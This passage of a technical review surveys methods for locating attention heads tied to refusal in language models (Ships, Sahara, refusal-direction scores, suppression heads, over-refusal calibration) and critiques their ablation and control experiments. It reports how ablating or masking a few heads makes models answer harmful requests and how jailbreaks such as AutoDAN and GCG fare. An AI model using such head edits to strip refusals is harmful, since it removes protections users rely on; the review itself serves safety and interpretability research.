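The angle in this version also doesn't show whether the model has become more or less likely to refuse. The score can also miss an ablation's effect completely. In the paper, U has one row for each request, so its columns describe how the requests relate to one another. If an ablation rotated the vectors for all the requests in the same way, U wouldn't change and the score would be zero. The rotation could still change the answer to every request, because the output of the unembedding matrix depends on the vectors' directions.

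Many heads have low scores and a few have high ones. As a check, Zhou and colleagues also ablated each of Llama's 1,024 heads in turn by making its attention uniform, then measured the attack success rate. Most heads had a negligible effect, and the few that noticeably raised the rate were the same on JailbreakBench and Malicious Instruct. This is strong evidence that the effect is specific to certain heads, since every other head serves as a control. However, the paper presents the result as a map of the heads and doesn't report how closely the Ships ranking matches the ranking by attack success.

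### Sahara and groups of heads

Several heads may affect refusal together, but testing every combination is impractical because Llama's 1,024 heads can form about 9 trillion groups of five. The Safety Attention Head Attribution Algorithm, or Sahara, uses a greedy search, which adds the best available head at each step. It first selects the head with the highest score for the whole collection. It then tests every other head together with the first and keeps the one that gives the pair the highest score. It repeats this step until the group reaches a chosen size, usually no more than five. A group of five requires about 5,100 evaluations.

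Sahara chooses its first head by scoring heads one at a time, so it can miss heads that back each other up. This limitation follows from Gong and colleagues' proof about dormant backups.

Ablating a group of three heads in Llama gave an attack success rate of about 0.72. The paper's introduction attributes this figure to a single head, but its results table lists it for three. Most of the increase came from the first head. On Malicious Instruct, ablating one head raised the rate by 0.63, two by 0.68 and three by 0.72. The increase fell to 0.70 with four heads and 0.66 with five.

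Choosing a separate set of heads for each request worked less well. Ablating the top head for each request raised the rate on Malicious Instruct by 0.66, but ablating the top two raised it by only 0.28. The second-ranked head may have a strong effect when ablated alone but reduce the effect when ablated with the first. The two methods also use different versions of Ships, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of searching for groups.

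### Two types of ablation, two sets of heads

The results so far come from uniform-attention ablation. Zhou and colleagues also tried output scaling, which shrinks a head's output almost to zero without changing where it attends. If refusal depends on these heads' normal output, output scaling should weaken it too. The table gives the average increase in attack success rate over groups of one to five heads.

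| Model | How heads were selected | Test set | Uniform attention | Output scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | For the whole set | Malicious Instruct | +0.68 | +0.02 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | For the whole set | JailbreakBench | +0.63 | 0.00 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | For each request | Malicious Instruct | +0.46 | +0.22 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | For each request | JailbreakBench | +0.50 | +0.30 |
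| Vicuna-7b-v1.5 | For the whole set | Malicious Instruct | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| Vicuna-7b-v1.5 | For the whole set | JailbreakBench | +0.33 | +0.08 |
| Vicuna-7b-v1.5 | For each request | Malicious Instruct | +0.20 | +0.15 |
| Vicuna-7b-v1.5 | For each request | JailbreakBench | +0.33 | +0.10 |

When the researchers selected heads for the whole set, output scaling had almost no effect on Llama. The contrast was smaller when they selected heads for each request, and with three heads it almost disappeared (0.32 against 0.33 on Malicious Instruct). In Vicuna, output scaling did slightly better on one of the test sets.

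The two types of ablation also rank heads differently. In Llama, the ten highest-scoring heads under uniform attention barely overlap with the top ten under output scaling. The uniform-attention list was more consistent across sets of requests. So the differences in the table may partly reflect which heads the researchers ablated, as well as how they ablated them.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the tagged heads extract information the model needs to recognise a harmful request. A head with uniform attention can no longer pick out the important words. Zhou and colleagues suggest that output scaling does little because models contain redundant components, which preserve a head's influence after it is removed. But Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backup components restored only about 70% of a missing component's effect. The remaining 30% might not show up in the attack success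 rate, which changes only when a refusal turns into an answer.

Another possible explanation is that output scaling removes what a head writes, whereas uniform attention makes it write something different. This difference matters most for a head that is normally inactive. Suppose a head gives 96% of its attention to the first token, whose value is 0, and 1% to each of four other tokens, whose values are all 5. Its output is 4 × 0.01 × 5 = 0.2, so scaling the output to zero changes it by 0.2. With uniform attention, each of the five tokens gets 20% and the output becomes 4 × 0.2 × 5 = 4, a change of 3.8, which is 19 times as large.

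Heads like this are common. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, report that almost 80% of the attention in the largest Llama 3.1 model goes to the first token on a typical prompt. They also describe a head in Gemma 7B that becomes active when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start token. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes a second kind of head, which attends mostly to one token but is still active. That token has a value vector of ordinary length, and the head passes the token's content to many positions. Output scaling would remove that content.

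In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how many heads a model can do without on a given input. They tested 14 models on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and zeroed the heads that appeared inactive on each question. On average, they could zero more than 12% of heads while keeping accuracy within 1 percentage point of the intact model's. In most models, comparing the average length of a head's output vectors with that of other heads in its layer was the best way to find these heads. Looking only for attention to the first token would have missed some of them.

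The same measurement could help explain the refusal results. If the heads identified by uniform attention write very little when the model reads a harmful request, ablating them probably disrupts refusal by adding an unusual signal. If the heads write a lot, Zhou and colleagues' explanation is more likely. The researchers didn't measure this, so both explanations remain possible.

A high score under uniform attention means that disturbing the head's attention changes how the model responds to harmful requests. It doesn't show that the model depends on the head's normal output, so it is a poor basis for deciding which heads are safe to remove to make a model smaller. A score for that purpose should use the same kind of ablation as the planned edit.

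The choice of score also affects which layers the tagged heads are in. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that Sahara's heads are mainly in early layers, while their own method, which uses a refusal direction, finds heads in middle and later layers. This may be because early heads influence refusal through later components, without writing along the refusal direction themselves.

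### Restoring the base model's attention weights

Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna both started from Llama-2-7b, and their top-ten lists overlap substantially whichever type of ablation the researchers used. Like the retrieval tag, the refusal tag may therefore carry over between models with the same base. The overlap also raises the question of whether safety training created these heads or used existing ones.

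Zhou and colleagues replaced all the attention weights in the safety-trained model with those of the base model and left the other weights unchanged. The combined model refused harmful requests almost as reliably as the safety-trained one. They conclude that attention's contribution to safety comes mainly from pretraining.

In the experiment, most of the refusal behaviour survives without the changes that safety training made to the attention weights, but this doesn't show that the base model's heads already had a safety function. They might supply general information about a request, such as its topic or the action it describes, which the feed-forward layers learned to use for refusal during safety training. A head can therefore become important for refusal without any change to its own weights. Tokui and colleagues similarly found that heads could pass the retrieval cut-off while their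 weights were frozen.

The swap may also have changed the attention heads only slightly. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared base models with their fine-tuned versions and found little or no difference in their measures of attention behaviour. If the same is true of Llama-2-7b-chat, replacing its attention weights would leave most heads working much as before. But the comparison used ordinary educational text, so it could have missed changes that appear only on harmful requests.

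### Side effects and incoherent answers

Ablating a head that many tasks depend on could affect refusal just by damaging the whole model. Zhou and colleagues checked for this by testing Llama on five sets of short questions covering reading comprehension, common sense and school science. Ablating the tagged heads reduced performance only slightly. Ablation with uniform attention usually left scores higher than pruning with two standard methods, SparseGPT and Wanda. Ablation with output scaling left scores closer to those after pruning.

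These tests make general damage a less likely explanation for the single-head results. But they require only short answers, and a model can still choose correctly among a few options after losing some of its ability to write coherent paragraphs. The attack success rate depends on answers of up to 128 tokens, so a test of long answers to harmless questions would be a closer comparison.

The attack success rate typically peaked at about three ablated heads and then declined as more were ablated, partly because the models began to produce meaningless strings, which the judge counts as harmless. A lower rate can therefore mean that the model has stopped working properly rather than become safer. Researchers who ablate heads should count incoherent answers separately from refusals, or they may underestimate how much refusal has weakened.

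The number of heads that can be ablated before a model's text degrades depends on the model, the heads and the type of ablation. Huang and colleagues masked heads' outputs in models with 784 to 1,024 heads each, and answers became very short or incoherent only when around 200 were masked. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) ablated heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models. It ablated fewer heads when generating text than when measuring internal representations, because ablating many can make generation collapse.

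## Other refusal scores and the safety edits they guided

Ablation scores such as Ships disable each head in turn and run the model again. Other refusal scores use measurements from the intact model, so one run per request covers every head. Some measure what a head writes, others where it attends. Researchers have used these scores to choose heads to remove or weaken, and to check whether safety training has made a model less dependent on a few heads.

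### Writing along the refusal direction

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues traced much of the refusal behaviour of language models to a single direction in the residual stream. To find it, a researcher averages the residual stream vectors for harmful requests at one layer, does the same for harmless requests, and subtracts:

r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

Each layer gives a different direction, and the researcher keeps the one that works best in tests. Adding this direction to the residual stream makes the model more likely to refuse.

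Huang and colleagues score a head by how much it writes along this direction at the last token of a harmful request:

score(h) = |o_h · r| / ‖r‖

Here o_h is the vector that the head adds to the residual stream and ‖r‖ is the length of r. Suppose r points along the first of two coordinates. A head that writes (3, 1) and a head that writes (−3, 1) both score 3, although the first pushes the model towards refusing and the second towards answering. The score also has no baseline from harmless requests, so a head that writes (3, 1) on every request scores 3 even though it doesn't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

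They tested the score on 50 AdvBench requests with four chat models from the Llama and Qwen families. For each request, they masked the outputs of the top-ranked heads and had another model, Llama Guard 3, judge the answer. Harmful answers became much more common after they masked even a moderate number of heads. In one example, Llama-3-8B gave a detailed harmful answer with 50 of its 1,024 heads masked. The rankings were similar across requests. In Llama-2, two heads in layer 12 and two in layer 16 ranked near the top every time.

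Huang and colleagues report no results for masking random heads, so some of the effect could come from general damage to the model. Qwen-7B-Chat showed signs of such damage. It said it wasn't sure what the user meant in response to 4% of the requests with 100 heads masked, 36% with 150 and 46% with 200.

The researchers also found that requests reworded by known jailbreak methods had lower total scores across their top eight heads. They conclude that jailbreaks work by bypassing the tagged heads. But a model that is about to comply will write less along the refusal direction whatever the reason, so the lower scores could be a result of the jailbreak's success rather than its cause.

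### Dropping heads during safety training

If refusal depends on a few heads, training might spread it over more of them. Huang and colleagues tried this with dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. Whenever the model trained on a harmful request, each head had a 50% chance of being off. The training code doubled the outputs of the remaining heads to keep the expected total the same. No heads were off during training on harmless requests. The loss was a weighted sum:

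loss = 0.2 · (loss on harmful requests) + 0.8 · (loss on harmless requests)

The training data was 256 harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, all paired with the model's own original responses. The training did not use the tags, because dropout affected every head in every layer equally. The researchers considered concentrating on the layers with the most tagged heads, but decided that this might suit only one model. They used the tags afterwards to measure the result. As they masked more of the top-ranked heads, the number of harmful answers increased much more slowly than it had before the training.

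The trained models also resisted automated jailbreak attacks better. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers before and after training.

| Attack | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Qwen | Qwen-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-GA | 38 → 0.7 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0.7 |
| AutoDAN-HGA | 71 → 0 | 100 → 1.3 | 100 → 2 | 100 → 21 |
| SI-GCG | 80 → 0 | 74 → 0 | 81 → 0 | 75 → 8 |
| Adaptive | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 2 | 100 → 4 |

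The improvement doesn't seem to come from the models refusing everything. On a set of harmless requests that look suspicious, Llama-2's refusal rate rose from 79% to 81%, while the other three models refused slightly less often than before. Across seven tests of general ability, the largest fall was 2.5 percentage points.

These effects are large, but they are measured against the original models. Comparison with a model trained for the same ten passes over the same data without dropout would show how much of the gain comes from the extra safety training alone. The slower rise in harmful answers under masking has the same limitation.

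### Refusing for safety and refusing from ignorance

Models also decline questions they can't answer. A score based on refusal could therefore tag heads that contribute to these refusals, and removing those heads might make a model invent answers. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, examined how far such refusals overlap with safety refusals.

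They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched questions. In one set, two questions ask how to find the phone number of a character in a novel, which doesn't exist, and of a resident in the user's apartment building, which is private. The two matching controls ask for the numbers of the Library of Congress and the building's management office. For each kind of refusal, subtracting the average vector for the controls from the average for the refused questions gives a direction, one for ignorance and one for safety.

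In six models, the cosine between the two directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 would mean identical directions. Son and colleagues then split each direction into a shared part, halfway between the two, and a remainder. With the directions scaled to length 1, the shared part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95 and the remainder 0.32 to 0.39. Both lengths can be calculated from the cosine c, as √((1 + c)/2) and √((1 − c)/2), so they are not further evidence of overlap.

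The overlap is asymmetrical. A classifier trained to separate unsafe questions from their controls also separated unanswerable questions from theirs with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on the unanswerable questions reached only 58% to 63% on the unsafe ones, where guessing would give 50%.

Their head score compares each refused question with its control:

score(h) = average of (o_h on the refused question − o_h on its control) · d

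Here d is the chosen direction, scaled to length 1. This score keeps the sign and gives zero to a head that writes the same vector on both questions, so it avoids both weaknesses of the score that Huang and colleagues use. Most heads scored close to zero. The stronger ones usually contributed to both kinds of refusal, and a smaller group contributed to only one.

Son and colleagues ran the ablation tests on three models they had trained to refuse both kinds of question. Removing the five heads that scored highest on the shared direction reduced the model's position along that direction more than removing random heads did. Removing the ten heads most specific to ignorance generally had the corresponding effect on the ignorance-specific direction, but in Gemma it also shifted the safety questions the opposite way.

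This test is partly circular. If a head adds 0.5 along a direction, removing it will subtract 0.5 unless later components respond, so heads with high scores should have larger effects than random ones. The researchers counted refusals after adding the two directions to the residual stream, but not after removing heads. Adding the directions made all three models refuse more of the control questions, although the effect was weaker in Gemma. This is evidence that the directions affect refusal, but it doesn't show that the tagged heads control it.

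### Heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* examines models that seem to recognise a harmful request while reasoning but then comply. To follow this process, the researchers trained a linear classifier on final-layer vectors from the last token before the answer. It estimates the probability of a refusal as:

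P(refusal) = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the model's vector, w and b are learned, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The classifier was more than 95% accurate on new examples. In poorly aligned models, the classifier's estimate was high for most of the reasoning and dropped sharply over the last few tokens that close the reasoning section. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop.

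In the classifier's training examples, all the refusals came from harmful requests and all the other answers came from harmless chats, so it could have learned to detect harmful topics instead of refusal. The sharp drop is some evidence against this, because the estimate falls while the topic stays the same.

To score one head, the researchers pass only that head's output at the drop through the classifier and leave out σ:

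score(h) = w · o_h + b

The constant b is the same for every head, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Heads with strongly negative values push the model away from refusing, and the paper calls them refusal suppression heads. There are few of them, mostly in deeper layers. Like direct logit attribution, the score follows only the direct path. It applies a classifier trained on final-layer vectors to the output of earlier heads.

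The researchers then set the outputs of the most negative heads to zero and rescaled the remaining output to keep the text coherent. Removing 3% of heads brought the attack success rate below 10%. For comparison, two unedited DeepSeek-R1 models with 7 and 8 billion parameters had rates of 31.2% and 32.0% on JailbreakBench. Removing 10% of heads more than doubled the classifier's refusal score.

General damage is a less obvious explanation for a change in this direction than for one where ablation makes a model comply. But incoherent answers could still account for part of the fall, and the researchers don't report a comparison with random heads or whether the edited models refused more harmless requests. They acknowledge that removing heads could harm other abilities and that self-repair could limit the benefit.

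For practical use, they recommend training instead. They ranked about 40,000 safety examples by how much the classifier's estimate dropped from the reasoning to the answer, then trained on the 700 with the largest drops. The table compares this selection with others, in percent.

| Training examples | JailbreakBench attack success, 8B / 7B | MMLU-Pro accuracy, 8B / 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 / 31.2 | 42.7 / 45.4 |
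| All 40,000 | 2.5 / 1.0 | 40.7 / 42.9 |
| 5,600 chosen by a language model | 4.0 / 1.5 | 40.8 / 43.7 |
| 700 with the largest falls | 5.0 / 3.0 | 41.7 / 44.7 |

Training on the small set achieved most of the safety gain and preserved more of the models' performance on exam questions. The results don't include a comparison with training on 700 random examples, so a small amount of any safety data might have done nearly as well. This edit used the classifier but not the head tags, since the training updated the whole model.

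### Attention to an empty reasoning section

Reasoning can weaken refusal. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen3 models with their thinking mode on and off. Turning it on raised the share of harmful responses from 15.4% to 22.9% in the 4-billion-parameter model and from 7.6% to 23.1% in the 32-billion-parameter model. With thinking off, the prompt still contains the markers that open and close the reasoning section, with only line breaks between them.

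In Qwen3-4B, Yan and colleagues looked for heads that attend to this empty section. For each harmful request, they found the position each head attended to most when the model predicted the first token of its response. They tagged heads whose preferred position moved to the empty section when thinking was off. For example, the preferred position of head 16 in layer 10 moved there from the word "assistant". The most influential tagged heads are in the lower layers.

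This is weak evidence that the heads play a role in refusal. The empty section exists only when thinking is off, so any head that attends mainly to the latest formatting tokens would shift its attention there. The researchers also selected the heads using only harmful requests, so a head whose attention shifts the same way on harmless requests would get the same tag.

Their ablation test is more informative. Removing the tagged heads lowered the refusal signal at the empty section more than removing an equal number of random heads from each layer. They measured this signal by comparing the model's internal vectors with the average difference between refusals and compliant responses, so the result concerns a representation linked to refusal, not actual refusals.

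After the model was trained on mathematical word problems, its refusal signal at the empty section fell by 44%, from 0.336 to 0.188, and the share of harmful responses rose by 8.7 percentage points. But the heads that most often made the attention shift did so only 0.8% less often, so the attention tag would not have detected the change in safety.

In another experiment, published in May 2026, zeroing up to 20 heads identified by their attention to the system prompt changed at most one refusal per model.

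### Heads that react to harmless nouns

Some refusals are mistakes. A model may refuse to explain how to kill a computer process because "kill" often appears in violent requests. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration*, looked for heads that cause such over-refusal. They used 30 pairs of questions, such as "How can I kill a process?" and "How can I kill someone?", which differ only in the target. Their score is:

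score(h) = average of (attention to the harmless target − attention to the harmful target)

They measure attention from the last token of the prompt. A head that gives 0.12 of its attention to "process" and 0.04 to "someone" scores 0.08 on that pair. The highest scores are mostly in the middle layers. The ranking was fairly stable across five separate sets of questions. The top-16 lists had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.78, the same as two lists that share 14 of their 16 heads.

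A high score could mean that a head links harmless nouns to refusal, as Wang and colleagues interpret it, or only that the head attends to informative nouns. A head of the second kind would also score high because the harmless targets in their examples are specific things, such as a process, a connection or a document, while the harmful ones are general words such as "someone" and "people". The score can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't measure what the head writes.

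The edit has three parts:

1. A check on the first generated token estimates whether the model is about to refuse. It compares the token's vector with the average of some common refusal phrases and with the request itself. If the vector isn't clearly closer to the refusal phrases, the model answers normally.
2. Otherwise, the method shrinks the outputs of the tagged heads for the first token.
3. It combines the model's logits with those of an unedited copy that has a strict safety prompt. For the first token, it subtracts a multiple of the copy's logits, which makes a refusal less likely. For later tokens, it takes a weighted average of the two sets, which restores some caution.

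The table shows the separate effects of the head edit and the combined logits in Llama-3-8B. The middle three columns give the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered. The last column gives the percentage of harmful requests that it responded to safely.

| Version | XSTest | OKTest | CoCoNot | Safe responses to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 79 | 85 | 94 | 93 |
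| Combined logits only | 81 | 77 | 92 | 86 |
| Head edit only | 92 | 70 | 98 | 86 |
| Both | 99 | 96 | 99 | 90 |

By itself, the head edit reduced over-refusal on two tests but increased it on OKTest, and it made the model less safe. In one example, the edited model wrote a hateful text that the unedited model had refused to write, and adding the combined logits restored the refusal. The full method works much better than either part, so its success is weak evidence of how well the score chooses heads.

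A more useful comparison applies the full method to different heads. When the method shrank the lowest-scoring heads instead of the highest-scoring ones, the model still answered 95% of the XSTest requests, compared with 99%. But it answered only 71% on OKTest, compared with 96%, and responded safely to only 48.5% of XSTest's unsafe requests, compared with 84%.

The choice of heads therefore matters, but the lowest-scoring heads aren't a neutral comparison. They attend more to the harmful target than to the harmless one, so they may help the model detect real danger. If so, weakening them would be especially harmful. Random heads from the same layers would be a fairer control.

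The focus on nouns mattered less. Selecting heads by their attention to words other than nouns, verbs and the last token gave 95% on OKTest, 97% on XSTest and 85% safe responses to the unsafe requests, almost the same as selecting by nouns. Selecting by verbs matched the noun version on the harmless requests, but reduced the share of safe responses to unsafe requests to 68%.

### Learned masks and edits across languages

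SafeSeek, the method of Yu and colleagues, learns on/off masks instead of scoring heads separately, much as DuoAttention learns gates. The components that stay on form a circuit. Because training adjusts all the masks together, it can in principle select heads that matter only as a group, which single-head scores miss. The selected set depends on the training loss and on how strongly that loss favours small circuits, so membership in the circuit does not measure how much a head matters by itself.

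*Soteria* (2025) changes the weights of heads linked to harmful output. It selects heads separately for each language, because safety training often works less well outside English. Another version finds heads that most languages share and keeps the most important half. Banerjee's doctoral thesis, *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2025), includes this work and reports large reductions in harmful output, both in languages with plentiful training data and in those with little.

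The work also compares editing the selected heads with editing random ones. On MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages, editing random heads lowered the share of harmful outputs in high-resource languages from 0.24 to 0.21 for Qwen and from 0.42 to 0.32 for Llama. The reduction for Llama is almost a quarter of the original rate, so a reduction of that size from editing the selected heads would not be evidence that the selection had helped.

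### Why the scores select different heads

The scores based on a single head's output or attention differ in what they measure, where their top-scoring heads are, and how researchers tested them.

| Source | What the score measures | Main location of top heads | Outcome measured after the head edit | Comparison heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Amount written along the refusal direction, ignoring sign | Middle and later layers | Harmful answers | None reported |
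| Son and colleagues | Change along a refusal direction compared with a matched control | Late layers in Llama and Qwen (shared direction) | Position along the direction | Random |
| *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* | Effect on a refusal classifier | Deeper layers | Harmful answers and classifier score | None reported |
| Yan and colleagues | Attention to an empty reasoning section | Lower layers | Internal refusal signal | Random, same layers |
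| Wang and colleagues | Extra attention to harmless targets | Middle layers | Answers to harmless and harmful requests | Lowest-scoring |

The two studies in this table that used random heads measured internal signals. The three that judged the models' answers report no results for random heads. Of the edits in this section, only Soteria's combines random heads with a measure of harmful output.

Sahara and the refusal-direction score favour different layers even in the same model, Llama-2-7b-chat, so differences between models can't explain all of the disagreement over layers.

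Both lists could be right. Suppose that head A, in layer 3, finds the dangerous word in a request and passes it on. Head B, in layer 16, uses that information to write +2 along the refusal direction, and head C, in layer 25, writes −2. The refusal-direction score is 0 for A, which writes nothing along that direction, and 2 for both B and C. A signed score separates B from C. An ablation score can detect A because B stops working without it. An attention score detects A if the researcher knows which word to look for, but it may miss B and C.

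The heads that a score identifies also depend on when it is measured and which prompts it compares. Head C may be inactive at the last token of the prompt because the model hasn't started reasoning, and it would appear only in a score taken when the reasoning ends. Comparing harmful with harmless requests identifies heads that detect danger, while comparing two requests with the same alarming verb identifies heads that respond to the verb's target.

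Removing A or B would weaken refusal, but removing C would strengthen it. A ranking that ignores the sign of each head's effect could place B and C side by side. Removing both B and C might leave the refusal rate almost unchanged, even though each has a strong effect by itself.

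## Testing whether a tag predicts the effect of an edit

Researchers who tag heads before editing them usually assume both that removing a tagged head will harm a behaviour and that the tagged head is the best place to change that behaviour. Either assumption can be true without the other. For example, a model might depend on a certain head to detect harmful requests, while adding a vector at any of a hundred other heads would change its answer just as well. Ablating a head tests only whether the behaviour depends on it. Finding the best place for an edit requires making the same edit, equally well, at different heads.

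### Zeroing one head instead of a mixture

Huang tested whether GPT-2 small needs particular heads to copy text. The prompts were short sequences of common words, such as "lamp river coat stone. lamp river coat", where the right continuation is "stone".

In an existing project, Huang found code that zeroed a 64-number slice after the output projection, where the contributions of all twelve heads in the layer are already mixed. To measure the effect of this mistake, Huang ablated each of the 144 heads both incorrectly and correctly, and recorded how far each ablation lowered the log-probability of the right word. The two sets of effects were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and their top-five lists shared no heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001 and the top-five lists again shared no heads.

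This mistake is easy to miss because the wrong version runs without errors and still changes the model's predictions. Huang's code therefore includes tests that check that the ablation zeroes all of the chosen head's numbers at the projection's input and changes no others there, and that switching the ablation off restores the original output.

### Accuracy near 0% and 100%

The intact model gave the right word for 99.5% of the copying prompts. Huang also tested it on addition problems with numbers from 1 to 20. It got none of them right, so damage can't lower its accuracy on addition. Damage lowers accuracy on copying only when it makes another word score higher than the right one.

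Log-probability reveals smaller changes than accuracy does. The right word's average log-probability on the copying task was −0.83 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.44. Ablating the heads that Huang selected lowered it by an average of 0.412 nats. This multiplies the probability by e^(−0.412), or 0.66, which reduces it to about 0.29. A word with a probability of 0.29 may well still rank first, so ablating a head could reduce the right word's probability by a third without changing accuracy.

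### Comparing the selected heads with 1,000 random sets

Some heads reach the top of a list partly by luck, so their effects look too large when measured on the examples used to choose them. Huang chose the top five heads on 100 of the copying prompts and measured their effects on the other 100. The order of the heads hardly changed between the two halves (rank correlation 0.974).

The comparison used 1,000 random sets of five heads and 1,000 layer-matched sets. Each layer-matched set replaced the selected heads with other heads from the same layers.

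| Heads | Average fall in log-probability when ablated | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Five selected heads | 0.412 nats | 0.353 to 0.474 (95% confidence interval) |
| Random sets | 0.029 nats | −0.033 to 0.113 (middle 90% of sets) |
| Layer-matched sets | 0.051 nats | 0.001 to 0.098 (middle 90% of sets) |

None of the random or layer-matched sets equalled the selected heads. Huang calculates the p-value for each comparison as:

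p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

The p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1), where B is the number of random comparison sets and k is the number that did at least as much damage as the selected heads. With k = 0 and B = 1,000, p is 1/1001, or about 0.001. If the selected heads were no different from random ones, each of the 1,001 sets would be equally likely to do the most damage, so the selected set would come first with probability 1/1001. Without the added ones, p would be zero, which would mean that a random set could never do as much damage, and 1,000 draws can't prove that.

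The value 1/1001 is the lowest p-value that 1,000 draws can produce, so it doesn't measure how far ahead the selected heads were. Fewer draws raise this minimum. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) recommends at least five random draws when ablating random heads has a large or surprising effect. Five draws give a rough idea of how much the results vary. But even if the tagged heads beat all five, p can't be lower than 1/6, or about 0.17, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 draws.

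The low p-value mainly confirms that the ranking is repeatable, because Huang both chose and tested the heads by ablation on prompts of the same form. It doesn't show what the heads do. Three of the five are in GPT-2 small's first layer, so they can't be induction heads. The figures also average the effects of ablating one head at a time. Because of self-repair, ablating all five together could do more damage than the individual effects suggest.

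### Effects on other tasks

Ablating a head can impair copying because the head matters for almost every task. To check for this, Huang subtracted the effect of ablating each head on addition from the effect on copying. Ablating the selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct sums by about 0.27 nats, two-thirds of the effect on copying, which left a difference of 0.139 nats.

The average difference for random sets was 0.011 nats, but about 77 of the 1,000 sets matched or exceeded the selected heads (p = 0.078). Huang then ran a larger test with 500 examples per task, after committing to report the result. Editing the selected heads still damaged copying far more than editing random heads did, but the difference between the two tasks fell to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, however, the selected heads were clearly more important for copying than for addition (p = 0.001).

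Addition is a weak comparison task because GPT-2 small can't do it. An ablation that lowers the probability of the right sum from 0.0006 to 0.0004 hasn't removed an ability. A task that the intact model gets right some of the time would be more informative.

Removing heads can also improve performance. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, searched for such heads in three models of about 3 billion parameters. For each task, they zeroed each head in turn and selected the ten whose removal gave the best results. They then tried every combination of up to three of these heads and tested the best combination on new examples. Accuracy rose for all 12 pairs of model and task, by 1.3 to 13.1 percentage points. The largest gain was for SmolLM3 on arithmetic, from 70.4% to 83.5%.

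Nguyen and colleagues also built a small mathematical model to explain how training could produce such heads. The model learns two tasks that share an input, which it must ignore for one task and use for the other. They prove that training can put the shared input's influence into one particular head, and that removing this head helps the first task and harms the second. They don't claim that this happened in the three language models, but the result is a good reason to test several tasks before deleting a head, because an edit that really improves one task may harm another.

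### Heads that work for patching but not for removal

A head's effect in one kind of intervention may not carry over to another. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) examines models that abandon a correct answer because of a misleading cue, such as a wrong answer suggested in the prompt. One experiment ranked heads using three types of cue, then patched the top eight together on prompts with a fourth type. This recovered 81% to 98% of the effect in a Llama model, depending on which type was left out, and 60% to 75% in a Gemma model. Random sets of heads averaged 1% to 6%.

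Ablation was much less effective. In four of the five models tested, ablating the best of 40 to 50 candidate heads lowered the rate at which the model followed the cue by at most 1 percentage point more than ablating a random head did. In the fifth, OLMo-2-7B, ablating the best head lowered this rate from 58% to 48%, but it also lowered accuracy on prompts without a cue from 100% to 83%.

Part of the difference may come from patching eight heads together but ablating only one. Even so, the patching result would be of little use to someone who wanted to make these models less suggestible by deleting a single head.

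### Making a model truthful through random heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether tagged heads are the best place for an edit. They started from inference-time intervention, an existing method for making models more truthful, and applied it to Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads. Their data came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The method has four steps:

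1. Run the model on questions paired with true or false answers, and record each head's output at the last token.
2. For each head, train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the output whether the answer was true. Tag the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.
3. For each tagged head, subtract the average output for false answers from the average for true ones. Scale the resulting direction by how much the head's output normally varies along it.
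4. Add a multiple of this vector to the head's output while the model writes its answers.

Wang and Veitch used judge models to rate the answers for truthfulness and informativeness, then multiplied the two average ratings. The score has to include informativeness because a model could otherwise avoid falsehoods by never answering the question.

The comparison used 16 random sets of 16 heads, with a steering vector made for each head in the same way. Steering the tagged heads worked much better than steering the random ones, which often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. This suggests that the tagged heads were the right place to edit.

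However, the comparison changes the quality of the edit as well as its location, because the tag and the steering vector come from the same recorded outputs. If a probe can't tell true answers from false ones at some head, the difference between the head's average outputs on true and false answers may be mostly noise. In that case, steering with that difference won't do much, even if a better vector at the same head would.

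Wang and Veitch therefore trained the edit separately for each set of heads. In a given layer, the trained edit adds this to the residual stream:

(a · o) · Σ_h W_h b_h, summed over the chosen heads h

Here b_h is a vector learned for head h, and W_h is the head's output matrix. The vector o contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, and a is a learned vector that determines how strongly to apply the edit to each token. Training used pairs of true and false answers to the same question, and raised the probability of the true answer relative to the false one until the change reached a set target.

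Applying this edit to the 16 tagged heads worked almost as well as training an edit across all the model's heads. But random sets of 16 heads often did just as well, including the sets that had barely responded to the simple steering vectors.

Wang and Veitch then drew 24 individual heads at random and trained an edit at each. Five of the edits worked as well as editing the whole model. None of those five heads had a high probe accuracy, so the probes hadn't identified the heads that worked. Location still made some difference, since the other 19 did less well. If the same proportion held across Alpaca-7B, about 200 of its heads would work equally well, although 24 heads are too few for a precise estimate.

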